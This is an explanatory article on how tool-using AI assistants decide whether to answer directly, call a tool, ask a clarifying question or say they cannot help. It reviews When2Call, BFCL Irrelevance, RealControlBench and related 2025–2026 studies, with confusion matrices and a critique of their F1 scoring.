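# When tool-using AI assistants should answer, call a tool, ask a question or say they cannot help

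## The four possible responses and when each is right

A tool-using AI assistant is a language model that can request outside software by name. These pieces of software are called tools, and they include web searches, calculators and customer database queries. Tools supply facts that training data could not contain, such as this afternoon's weather, and let the assistant act, for instance by sending an email or refunding an order. When a user makes a request, the assistant can answer from what it already has, call a tool, ask the user for a missing detail, or say that it cannot do what the user wants.

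Most early tests of tool use supplied the right tool and a complete request, then checked whether the model filled in the call correctly, so they did not test how it chose between responses. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests cases where calling a tool may be wrong, and sorts the model's behaviour into the four responses above.

### How a tool call works

A developer starts by describing each tool in text. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and its inputs, and it marks the required parameters, the inputs without which the tool cannot run. Take a school assistant, loosely based on an example that Ross and colleagues use, whose only tool looks up student IDs. In simplified form its description might read:

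```
{
  "name": "get_student_id",
  "description": "Returns a student's ID number.",
  "parameters": {"student_name": "text", "school": "text"},
  "required": ["student_name", "school"]
}
```

The model receives tool descriptions as part of its prompt. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who build on the GPT models, explains that OpenAI's system inserts them into the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation, where they take up space and cost money like any other text.

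Now a user asks for the ID of Tom Becker at Northgate School. In place of an ordinary reply, the model can write a tool call, a short piece of structured text, usually in the data format JSON:

```
{"name": "get_student_id",
 "arguments": {"student_name": "Tom Becker", "school": "Northgate School"}}
```

At this point the query has not run. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's software runs the query and sends the result (say, 40217) back to the model with the conversation so far. The model then replies that Tom Becker's ID is 40217. If it needs more information, it writes another call, and the process repeats until it gives a final answer. Some tools run on the model provider's servers rather than the developer's, but the order of events is the same.

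In *Handle tool calls*, Anthropic suggests that when a call lacks a required parameter, the developer's software can return an error message, and Claude then tries again with the missing value filled in. This works if the value, such as a location or a school, is somewhere in the conversation and the model left it out. If the user never gave the value, the model can only complete the call by making one up.

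Developers can also take the decision away from the model. OpenAI offers a setting that forces at least one tool call and another that forbids tool calls. The first makes the model query a database even when a user asks "What does GPA stand for?" The model can choose among all four responses only in the default, automatic mode.

### The conditions

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the assistant's state at turn $t$ as $s_t = (h_t, T)$, where $h_t$ is everything the assistant has seen and done so far and $T$ is the set of available tools with their descriptions. In this formulation, each state has one right response.

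A direct answer is right when the model can already meet the request correctly. For example, the school assistant should explain that "GPA" stands for grade point average without calling a tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists stable knowledge, creative tasks and ordinary conversation as cases for a direct answer. It also reserves tool calls for answers that are not "already in context", so if the lookup returned Tom's ID two messages ago, the assistant can repeat it without a second lookup.

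A tool call is right when a tool fits the job and the assistant has a value for every required parameter. For example, a request for the ID of Tom Becker at Northgate School meets both conditions, and the assistant could not answer it from general knowledge.

Suppose the user asks only for Tom Becker's ID. The tool fits but the school is missing, so the assistant should ask a clarifying question. Asking is right only when the missing detail is essential and the user has to supply it. If the school came up earlier or another tool could find it, the assistant doesn't need to ask. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to label training examples, and their instructions warned it not to treat a question as a safe default. If the assistant has enough to answer or act, it should do so.

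The request for Tom's maths grade at Northgate School includes every necessary detail, but the tool returns only student IDs, so the assistant should say it cannot help. Imagining a full answer to a clarifying question distinguishes this case from the previous one. There, naming the school would allow the ID lookup to go through, whereas here no detail about terms or teachers would make the tool return a grade. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction. After the model correctly asks a question, a scripted user supplies the missing input, and after it correctly admits inability, the missing tool becomes available. In both cases the model should then make the call.

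### The grid of errors

With four right responses and four chosen ones there are sixteen combinations, twelve of them mistakes.

| Right response | Model answers | Model calls a tool | Model asks | Model says it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer ("What does GPA stand for?") | Correct | Tool overuse: a lookup for nothing | Needless question: "At which school?" | Needless admission of inability: "I can only look up IDs" |
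| Call (Tom's ID, school given) | Tool underuse, and answer hallucination if it makes up an ID | Correct | Needless question: asks for the school again | Needless admission of inability: "I have no access to records" |
| Ask (Tom's ID, no school) | Answer hallucination: makes up an ID | Parameter hallucination: makes up a school | Correct | Needless admission of inability: gives up when one detail would do |
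| Say it cannot (Tom's maths grade) | Answer hallucination: makes up a grade | Tool hallucination: calls a "get_grade" tool that does not exist | Needless question: "Which term?" | Correct |

The bottom cell of the tool column covers two different errors. A model may invent a grade tool, or it may call the real ID lookup, which cannot help. To separate the two, Ross and colleagues measure tool hallucination only on questions that come with no tools, where any tool the model calls must be invented.

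Zhou and colleagues give an example of parameter hallucination from one of their comparison models. A user asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company, and the model added Apple. When the user later specified Zeta Corp, the model added that too but left Apple on the list. In another of their cases, the model needlessly asked the user for zip codes when it had a tool that finds a city's zip code.

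An assistant can also choose the right kind of response and still carry it out wrongly. In a third case, the assistant had to count the characters in two files and set a ticket's priority based on the counts. The comparison model was right to call a tool, but it ran the counting tool on the folder instead of the files and got no usable counts. It set the priority anyway, and got it right only by luck.

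### What moves the right response

Zhou and colleagues define the right response by the conversation and the tools, but the choice between answering and calling a tool also depends heavily on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem unless it solved the problem in all ten attempts. By that standard, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on about 14% of the problems and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 52%. A looser standard would lower both figures, but many of these problems still belong in the first row of the grid for one model and in the second row for the other. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built test tasks at three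 levels of difficulty and checked those levels by making models answer without tools. Most models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on the middle-level tasks, so the question alone does not determine whether a call is needed.

An assistant's tools can change from one deployment to the next. If the school assistant is given a grade lookup, the question about Tom's maths grade moves from the bottom row to the second. In some systems, the list of tools can also grow during a conversation. OpenAI, for example, lets its newer models search for more tools and load them. An assistant that can do this should probably search before it says it cannot help.

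The right response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Claude Opus is much more likely to notice the gap and ask, according to Anthropic, while Claude Sonnet may fill in New York. That guess is fairly harmless because the user sees the city's name and corrects it, and some users would prefer it to a question. Guessing Tom Becker's school is much more harmful if a disciplinary letter then goes to the wrong family. Stakes also affect the choice between answering directly and calling a tool. Ross and colleagues left calculation questions out of their test set because a calculator makes the answer more reliable but uses computing power and makes the user wait, and users will differ on whether that is worthwhile.

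Questions take up the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent (an assistant that works through a task on its own) that can either search for a missing piece of information or ask a human, who charges a fee for each question and is not always available. For a single stuck task, the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. The agent may go on searching while it waits for the human. If the fee is very large, it keeps searching before it asks, even past the point where it would stop if a question were already pending. So the right response to the same request can change from searching to asking after a few failures. Tool calls also have a price. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) tried stating that price in the description of a search tool, and one version also gave the number of calls left.

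### The same choice at every step

In a long task, the assistant has to choose again after each action, because each result changes the situation. Suppose it looks up Tom Becker at Northgate School and finds two students with that name. It should now ask which one the user means, although it had no reason to ask before the lookup.

Early mistakes also affect later steps. In Zhou and colleagues' zip code case, the user was planning a drive and wanted 30 gallons of fuel added to the tank, for a total of 40. After its needless question at the start, the comparison model never worked out the distance or added the fuel, so the car still held 10 gallons at the end.

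A justified question can come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report for calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones. They measured the effect of delay by removing one piece of information from each of 84 task variants and supplying it at fixed points during the run. On one set of tool-use tasks, when the missing information concerned the goal and arrived a tenth of the way through, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time. The success rate fell to 50% when the information arrived three tenths of the way through and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as the 40% for agents that never received it. The groups compared are small, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model, so the steep drop is more reliable than the exact percentages.

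### Counting right and wrong choices

To score a model, researchers run it on many requests whose right response they have fixed in advance and count how often it lands in each cell of the grid. The resulting table is a confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for the school assistant, with ten requests of each kind:

| Right response | Answered | Called | Asked | Said it cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
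| Answer | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Call | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Say it cannot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 40 |

The correct choices, on the diagonal, make up 23 of the 40, an accuracy of 57.5%, but accuracy doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the assistant made. It made 18 tool calls, of which 9 were right, so its *precision* for calls is 9/18, or 0.50. Ten requests needed a call and nine got one, so its *recall* is 9/10, or 0.90. This means it rarely misses a needed call but often makes one when it should not. Six of its nine wrong calls fall in the "Ask" row, where it made up a school instead of asking for one.

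Admissions of inability show the reverse pattern. The assistant said it could not help only once, and it was right, so its precision is 1.00. But it should have said so ten times, so its recall is 0.10.

F1 combines the two figures through their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean is 0.64 for tool calls and 0.18 for admissions of inability. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers being averaged. An ordinary average for admissions of inability would have been 0.55, which is misleadingly high for an assistant that almost never admits a limit.

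Direct answers score 0.82 here and questions 0.42. The macro F1, which is the plain average of the four F1 scores, is 0.52. Macro F1 is most useful when some kinds of request are rare. If 97 of 100 requests need a tool call and one belongs to each of the other three kinds, an assistant that always calls a tool reaches 97% accuracy but a macro F1 of about 0.25. Neither accuracy nor macro F1 accounts for how much harm an error does, so a made-up maths grade counts no more than an unnecessary "Which term?"

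## How the four-way choice is measured

Ross and colleagues presented When2Call at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025, and researchers were still building on it in October 2026. It contains 3,652 requests. The right response is a tool call for 1,295 of them, a clarifying question for 1,062 and an admission of inability for the other 1,295. A direct answer is never right because When2Call includes only requests that need a tool, so an assistant that answers from its own knowledge must be making the answer up.

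This makes answer hallucination easy to count, but the test has no questions like "What does GPA stand for?", so it cannot detect when an assistant looks up things it already knows. The models choose from four responses but the answer key uses only three, which also causes problems in scoring.

### Three requests from one

Ross and colleagues took human-written requests, along with the tool descriptions and correct tool calls, from the "Live" portion of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public ranking of how well models use tools. They used Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, to sort the requests and write new ones.

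Mixtral first classified each request by what was needed to answer it. A question about the specific heat capacity of water needs public data, for example, while one about tomorrow's weather in London needs real-time information. The team dropped calculations, as well as requests that a knowledgeable model could answer unaided. In the finished test, 2,178 items need real-time information, 534 need a database and 940 need something else, such as software for modelling populations.

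Each surviving request became up to three test items. Suppose the original had been the request for Tom Becker's ID at Northgate School.

- The first item keeps the request unchanged, and the right response is the original tool call.
- For the second, the team picked a required parameter, here the school, and told Mixtral to rewrite the request without it. They banned phrases like "a specific location", which would have pointed to the gap. The result might be "What is Tom Becker's student ID?", and the right response is to ask for the school.
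- For the third, Mixtral read the tool descriptions and wrote a new request that none of the tools could meet, such as "What grade did Tom Becker get in maths last term?" The team wanted a related request, because a question about the weather would be too easy to tell apart from a student database.

The test includes the second kind of item only when the tool has at least two required parameters, so it has 233 fewer items of that kind. Removing a tool's only required parameter would leave an empty request such as "What is the current stock price?"

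Mixtral also wrote the wrong replies, so every item has four replies: a direct answer, a tool call, a question and a statement that it cannot help. For the direct answer, Mixtral had to assume it knew the answer, guess any missing details and leave out disclaimers. Most items (2,682) offer two or more tools, 712 offer one, and 258 offer none, which are the only items that count towards the tool hallucination rate.

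### Multiple choice or a judge

With an open model, researchers can read off the probability it gives to any piece of text. Ross and colleagues used this to turn the test into multiple choice without showing the model the options. The model receives the tool descriptions and the request, and the software calculates how probable each of the four prepared replies would be as the next thing it writes. The most probable reply counts as the model's choice. If $x$ is the prompt and $y^{(k)}$ is reply $k$, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words), then

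$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_k \sum_j \log p\left(y^{(k)}_j \mid x,\; y^{(k)}_{<j}\right)$$

Long replies are at a disadvantage here because each extra token multiplies the reply's probability by a number below one. The paper therefore also reports a length-normalised accuracy, calculated after dividing each reply's summed log-probability by its length in bytes.

This adjustment can make a large difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has an accuracy of 37.8% in the published table of choices but 46.1% with length normalisation, which is about 300 more correct items. The table apparently counts the unadjusted choices. About 90% of the errors it lists are tool calls, and the other errors are too few to account for the whole improvement, so at least some of the model's mistaken tool calls come from the scoring rule.

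Multiple choice takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It also avoids a known problem with lettered options, whose order can change a model's score. But it measures which of Mixtral's four replies is most likely under the model, and the model might have written something else. It also gives the model no chance to reason first, which can matter a great deal. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call* (a different paper from the one by Wu and colleagues with the same main title), let Qwen3.5-4B write its own replies to When2Call requests. In the cases that needed a question, it asked for the missing detail 36% of the time with reasoning off and 59% with reasoning on. It made necessary calls about as often in both settings.

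Closed models such as GPT-4o don't provide the probabilities that multiple choice requires. For these, Ross and colleagues let the model reply freely and had GPT-4 Turbo sort each reply into one of the four types. GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to know which type was right, because it only classified the reply. To save money, they used 300 items, 100 for each right response. With 300 items, an accuracy of 61% has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. Only 18 of the items have no tools, so one more reply that invents a tool raises the tool hallucination rate by more than five points.

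A judge that only sorts replies into the four types will also accept a call to the wrong tool or with the wrong inputs. Shi and colleagues checked for these errors on requests where a call was right, using a second judge that required the exact tool name and matching inputs. Of the calls they compared, 73% of Qwen3.5-9B's and 54% of Gemma 3 4B's met both requirements.

Checking only how a reply begins can also miss needless tool calls. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained a model to imitate two specialised ones, and it learned to call tools in some cases where it should have replied in words. Among all cases that needed a reply in words, one correction cut the share of replies that opened with a call from 14.5% to 3.4%. But the share with a call anywhere in the reply only fell from 14.2% to 13.5%, because the model now wrote some text before calling the tool.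 These figures come from the paper's own test data, but When2Call's multiple-choice version has the same problem, since none of its four standard replies is an ordinary sentence followed by a call.

### The Berkeley irrelevance test

BFCL's Irrelevance category contains requests that the available tools don't fit. A model passes an item if it makes no tool call, whatever it does instead. If a user asked the school assistant for Tom's maths grade, "He got a B", "Which term?" and "I can only look up IDs" would all pass, although the first is a fabrication and answering the second wouldn't help. The tools in this category are often unrelated to the request, which makes the mismatch easy to spot.

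A good Irrelevance score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles the four-way choice well. Ross and colleagues tested 21 models, including their own, with the multiple-choice method. Of these, xLAM 7B, from a family of models built for tool use, had the best Irrelevance score (79.8%) but the lowest accuracy on When2Call (42.7%). GPT-4 Turbo scored only 35.6% on Irrelevance, far below GPT-4o's 83.8%, yet did slightly better than GPT-4o on When2Call.

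### What the 2024 models did

Ross and colleagues published confusion matrices for seven models, five of which are in the table. The models all date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants, but they show how differently models can fail at the same task. The last column is for Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on similar questions.

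| Right response | Model's response | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | xLAM 7B | Trained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call (1,295) | Called | 1,287 | 1,078 | 1,116 | 756 | 992 |
| | Asked | 5 | 201 | 167 | 393 | 148 |
| | Said it cannot | 0 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 138 |
| | Answered | 0 | 14 | 11 | 133 | 17 |
| Ask (1,062) | Asked | 44 | 634 | 684 | 640 | 681 |
| | Called | 1,009 | 410 | 365 | 332 | 259 |
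| | Said it cannot | 5 | 2 | 1 | 27 | 107 |
| | Answered | 4 | 16 | 12 | 63 | 15 |
| Say it cannot (1,295) | Said it cannot | 50 | 78 | 56 | 164 | 850 |
| | Asked | 115 | 645 | 599 | 568 | 249 |
| | Called | 1,030 | 453 | 478 | 314 | 106 |
| | Answered | 100 | 119 | 162 | 249 | 90 |

(The first block for Llama adds up to 1,292, three short of the total.)

Llama 3.1 70B usually called a tool even when it should not have. It called one in 1,009 of the 1,062 cases where it should have asked a question (a parameter hallucination rate of 95%) and in 1,030 of the 1,295 cases that no tool could solve. Its near-perfect record on cases that needed a tool therefore does not show good judgement, because a program that always called a tool would do just as well on them.

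Qwen 2.5 7B called tools less and asked more, but often at the wrong time. Of its 1,480 questions, 634 were correct and 846 were wrong. It asked 645 of the wrong ones in the 1,295 cases it should have declined, and the other 201 when it already had everything it needed. A question about an impossible request may be worse for the user than a refusal, because they go to the trouble of answering and still get nothing.

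Size made little difference within this family. Qwen 2.5 72B, which is ten times larger, responded that it could not help in only 56 of the 1,295 cases, compared with 78 for the smaller model.

xLAM 7B held back even when it should have acted. In the 1,295 cases that needed a call, it asked a needless question 393 times and made up an answer 133 times, and it made the call in only 58%. This restraint helps explain its high score on Irrelevance, where not calling is always correct.

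Of these five models, only the trained 8B model said it could not help in most of the cases where that was the correct response. It also said so 138 times when a tool would have worked, far more often than the other four.

### Problems with the F1 scores

Ross and colleagues' main score is macro F1. For one type of response, F1 can also be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct choices}}{\text{times chosen} + \text{times it was right}}$$

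No item has a direct answer as its right response, so the number of correct direct answers is always zero, and so is the F1 for that type. Because the score averages F1 across all four types, a model that answered directly once by mistake and got everything else right would score just under 75.

The authors print 52.4 for the trained 8B model, and the table above reproduces it. The model called a tool 1,357 times in total, asked 1,078 times and admitted inability 1,095 times:

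$$\text{Calls: } \frac{2 \times 992}{1357 + 1295} = 74.8\%$$

$$\text{Questions: } \frac{2 \times 681}{1078 + 1062} = 63.6\%$$

$$\text{Admissions: } \frac{2 \times 850}{1095 + 1295} = 71.1\%$$

Averaging over all four types, including the zero for direct answers, gives 52.4. Averaging over only the three types that can be right would give about 70, close to the model's accuracy of 69.1% in the same table.

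The same calculation reproduces the printed F1 for six of the seven models with a published matrix. The exception is Llama 3.1 70B, which scores 55.7 for calls, 7.2 for questions, 7.4 for admissions and zero for direct answers, an average of 17.6. The authors print 37.8, which is exactly its plain accuracy, so they probably copied the wrong number. Correcting the error moves the model from the highest F1 to the second lowest among the 15 models that the authors did not train themselves, between two smaller Llama models with 16.6 and 17.9.

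GPT-4o's score has a different problem. On the 300 judged items, its accuracy and its F1 are both 61.3. For a given accuracy, the four-type average is highest when the correct choices are spread evenly over the three right responses and every mistake is a direct answer, because a wrong call, question or admission would lower the F1 for that type. In this best case the F1 for each of the three is

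$$\frac{2 \times 61.3}{61.3 + 100} = 76.0\%$$

Averaging that with the zero gives 57.0, so GPT-4o cannot have reached 61.3 on the same average as the other models. GPT-4 Turbo cannot have reached its printed 64.6 either, because its average could be at most 58.7.

One possible explanation is that some software leaves a type out of the average if it never occurs. If GPT-4o gave no direct answers in 300 replies, the program would have divided the total by three instead of four. A single direct answer would add that type back to the average as a zero and cut the score by about a quarter.

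This undermines two of the paper's comparisons. The trained 8B model has a length-normalised accuracy of 70.0%, against 64.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, and an F1 of 66.1 against 64.6 with judge scoring. Neither result supports Ross and colleagues' statement that the GPT-4 models outperform their own trained models, although the 8B model was trained on similar questions and the F1 gap is well within the margin of error.

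They also conclude that multiple choice underrates models trained on When2Call, because the 8B model's F1 rises from 52.4 to 66.1 when a judge scores its answers. They suggest that such models learn particular phrasings and then assign lower probability to Mixtral's wording. That may be true, but if the judge score leaves out the fourth type, the comparable multiple-choice score is about 70, and the rise disappears. Accuracy is safer for comparing models on this test.

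### How good the questions are

Because Mixtral wrote two thirds of the requests, the paper includes a check by hand of 50 requests that no tool should be able to meet and 50 with a missing detail. It gives the overall quality of the questions as 92% in the section on limitations and 82% in the appendix. The checklist explains most of the gap, because it records 9 problems in the first group and none in the second. That leaves 91% of the 100 requests without problems, and the 82% is correct only for the first group.

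The flaws are concentrated in the requests that an assistant should decline. With a sample of 50, the true rate of flaws there could be from about 10% to 31%. Four of the nine flawed requests mention something as if the user had already introduced it, and two use vague terms instead of specific values. A clarifying question would be a reasonable reply to some of these six, but When2Call would count it as an error. Even if a question were reasonable for all six, they would make up only about 12% of the requests that an assistant should decline, whereas Qwen 2.5 7B asked a question in half of such requests.

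The other three can be partly answered without a tool. Ross and colleagues give the example of a request to forecast tree growth in Yellowstone National Park, where the answer "the trees will grow a moderate amount" is vague but not exactly false. They also found that a few of the prepared responses saying the assistant cannot help include a question, which blurs the difference between that option and asking a question.

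### Scores of newer models

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues published results for several models from 2025 and 2026 and for the older GPT-4o mini. For the Qwen3 models, they also reported BFCL Irrelevance scores from a later version of the leaderboard.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Called a tool when none existed | Direct answers | BFCL Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.5% | 81.9 | 10% | 6% | not reported |
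| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 69.4% | 72.8 | 41% | 17% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.6% | 60.3 | 59% | 12% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 45.2% | 50.3 | 15% | 33% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 42.3% | 32.6 | 83% | 5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 35.1% | 17.8 | 95% | 1% | 79.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 23.9% | 24.9 | 24% | 20% | not reported |

Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, does much better than any model Ross and colleagues tested, and the flawed questions alone cannot explain why it still gets a fifth of the items wrong. Because it gave some direct answers, its F1 of 81.9 would be impossible under the original four-type average. Zhou and colleagues must therefore have averaged differently, so their F1 scores cannot be ranked with the original ones.

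The four Qwen3 models score almost the same on Irrelevance, between 79% and 82%, but their accuracy on When2Call ranges from 35% to 69%. An assistant that called a tool every time would score 35.5% on When2Call, slightly more than Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Oddly, this model avoids a call in 80% of the Irrelevance cases but makes one in 95% of the cases where it has no tools. Differences in prompts or scoring may partly explain this. MiniMax-M2.5 scored well below 35.5%, which seems to reflect the format of its replies more than its judgement.

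Both papers report results for GPT-4o mini. Ross and colleagues found an accuracy of 54.2% and a tool hallucination rate of 41%, while Zhou and colleagues found 57.6% and 59%. The accuracies are fairly close, but the hallucination rates differ much more, and the 41% rate is based on about 18 items.

Shi and colleagues tested six small models from three recent families and had a judge classify their replies. All six made over 90% of the necessary calls, but they were much worse at asking for missing details:

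| Model | Called when a call was right | Asked when a question was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 99% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 6% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 92% | 35% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92% | 42% |

The overall accuracies in this study, between 55% and 70%, exclude the 1,295 requests that the assistant should decline, so they are higher than they would be on the full test. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 69.9%, but it declined only 486 of all 3,652 requests. Even if it was right to decline all 486, its accuracy on the full test would be at most about 58%.

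In these two studies, small models were still over-calling tools well after 2024, and the best score among the newer models tested is much higher than the best from 2024. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### How later studies changed the test

Many later studies use the When2Call requests but score the replies more simply. *From Text to Voice* (2026), a study of voice assistants, uses a script to check whether each reply is a tool call and calculates F1 from the results. This method has the same flaw as the Irrelevance test, because it scores a made-up answer the same as a sensible question.

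Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, keep three options: call a tool, ask for information or decline. They leave out the direct answer, which fits the answer key. They sample several replies to the same request and estimate each option's probability from how often it comes up. They then adjust these probabilities using examples with known right responses, so that a model that tends to call tools too often can be corrected before it chooses.

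*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the choice to calling or not calling. It gives the correct responses in the test set as about 57% tool calls, 12% direct answers, 14% questions and 17% admissions of inability. The test set's original paper gives 35% tool calls, 0% direct answers, 29% questions and 35% admissions of inability. The 2026 percentages look more like the replies of a model that calls tools too often than like the correct responses.

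RealControlBench, from October 2026, is the most demanding version. Cai and colleagues removed the prepared replies, so models have to write their own, and filtered the items down to 3,109: 1,226 that need a call, 873 that need a question and 1,010 that the assistant should decline. The filter removed 22% of the original requests that the assistant should decline and 18% of those with a missing detail, but only 5% of those that needed a call, which makes the mix somewhat easier for a model that calls too often.

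Their scoring is also stricter than a judge that only sorts replies by type. A call must have a valid tool name and valid inputs, and a reply in words must be coherent as well as of the right type. Without any extra instructions or changes to the model, Gemma 2 9B got 38.7% of first responses right, Qwen3-8B 32.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 25.7%. All the first-response scores, with and without such changes, are multiples of 1/600, which suggests that the authors ran the models on 600 items rather than all 3,109.

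The scripted follow-up turn then tests whether the model makes the right call. Gemma got both steps right in 20.5% of cases, Qwen in 13.0% and Llama in 2.0%. Cai and colleagues also ran 600 longer conversations from BFCL, a third of them with a missing detail and a third with a missing tool. BFCL's own checks cover what the tools did and whether the model made unnecessary calls. The researchers added a judge to check whether the model asked for the missing detail or explained that it could not proceed. Qwen passed both kinds of check in 8.3% of the conversations, Llama in 3.0% and Gemma, the best of the three on single requests, in 0.5%.

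## When a tool call is needed, useful and worth its cost

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues measured whether using a tool improved on what the model would have written alone, which When2Call cannot show. They ran every task three times: with no tool, with the tool forced, and with the model free to choose. Comparing the first two runs shows what the tool changes for a particular model, and the third run shows whether the model calls the tool where it helps. They tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using web search on three sets of questions and a calculator on three sets of arithmetic problems.

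### Need, benefit and affordability

Let $s_0(x)$ be a model's score on task $x$ without the tool and $s_1(x)$ its score with the tool forced, both between 0 and 1. The model *needs* the tool if $s_0(x)$ falls below an acceptable level. On questions with a single correct answer, this simply means that the model gets the question wrong by itself. The *benefit* of the tool is the difference between the two scores:

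$$\Delta(x) = s_1(x) - s_0(x)$$

No score can exceed 1, so the benefit is at most $1 - s_0(x)$. A model that scores 0.95 alone can gain at most 0.05 from a search, but it can lose far more. A model that scores low alone could gain a lot from a search, but this isn't guaranteed.

One of the calculator tasks shows that a model can need a tool without benefiting from it. The models had to square numbers of up to 40 digits. Without a calculator, Llama 3.2 3B got all 1,000 problems wrong and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct got nearly all of them wrong, so both needed help almost every time. With the calculator, the Qwen model got 95% right and Llama still got none right.

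Need depends only on the model and the task, so running the model without the tool is enough to measure it, and a predictor of need can ignore the tool. Benefit also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses the result. Predicting the benefit of a search therefore requires guessing which pages it will return.

*Affordability* adds the cost. If there is only enough money for $K$ calls, the best plan is to spend them on the set $S_K$ of tasks with the largest positive benefits, for a total gain of

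$$\text{Gain}_K = \sum_{x \in S_K} \Delta(x)$$

If each call has a price instead, a call is worthwhile when its expected benefit is worth more than the price.

### Search on 500 entities

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues took 500 names of people, places, organisations and other things from real ChatGPT conversations. Almost half of the names have no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked each model, "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [name]?" GPT-4o then split each answer into separate claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims it judged correct. An answer with no claims scores zero, so a model that says only that it doesn't recognise a name gets the same score as one whose claims are all false.

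The researchers sorted the scores into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 or more), and treated anything below high as a need for search. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, their counts work out as follows:

| Without search | Higher band with search | Same band | Lower band | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle (needs help) | 154 (44%) | 188 | 8 | 350 |
| High (does not) | 0 | 102 | 48 (32%) | 150 |
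| All | 154 (31%) | 290 (58%) | 56 (11%) | 500 |

Search made answers worse for some names, including "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and got a perfect score. With search, it wrote about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and made enough mistakes to score 0.58.

The 58% overstates how often search made no difference, because the middle band is so wide that an answer's score can rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without leaving it. The exact score was higher with search on about 300 of the 500 names, but only 154 of those answers moved up a band. The other 150 or so, about half of the "same band" group, improved at least slightly but stayed in the same band.

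The 32% probably overstates the harm. Answers in the high band can only stay there or fall, and some got there through a lucky choice of claims or a lenient check. A second attempt would lower some of those scores, and raise some low ones, even if search had no effect. Harm was also less common on completeness, where only 11% of answers that already had top marks lost marks with search.

Tool calls also have mixed effects in agents that answer questions about images using tools such as text recognition and object detection. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) made such an agent give an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. In the other 78.3% the choice of answer did not change, although some of those calls may have helped at a later step.

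### Letting the model choose

The next table gives the average score on the 500 names, with the share of questions searched in brackets. "Hindsight" takes the better of the no-search and forced-search scores on each question.

| Model | No search | Forced search | Model chooses | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
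| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

No model did better by choosing when to search than by searching every time, but some chose quite well given how little they searched. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.11 from searching on 30% of the questions. Searching on a random 30% would have gained only about 0.045, so the model picked questions where search helped more than average. GPT-5.5 searched about as often and gained nothing, though search would have helped it little on average.

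Mistral never searched, which lowered its score by 0.13. The wording of the task may partly explain why it didn't search, since asking for "what you know" sounds like asking for an answer from memory. The same model searched 80% of the time on a set of 314 short factual questions, such as who won a prize in 2024.

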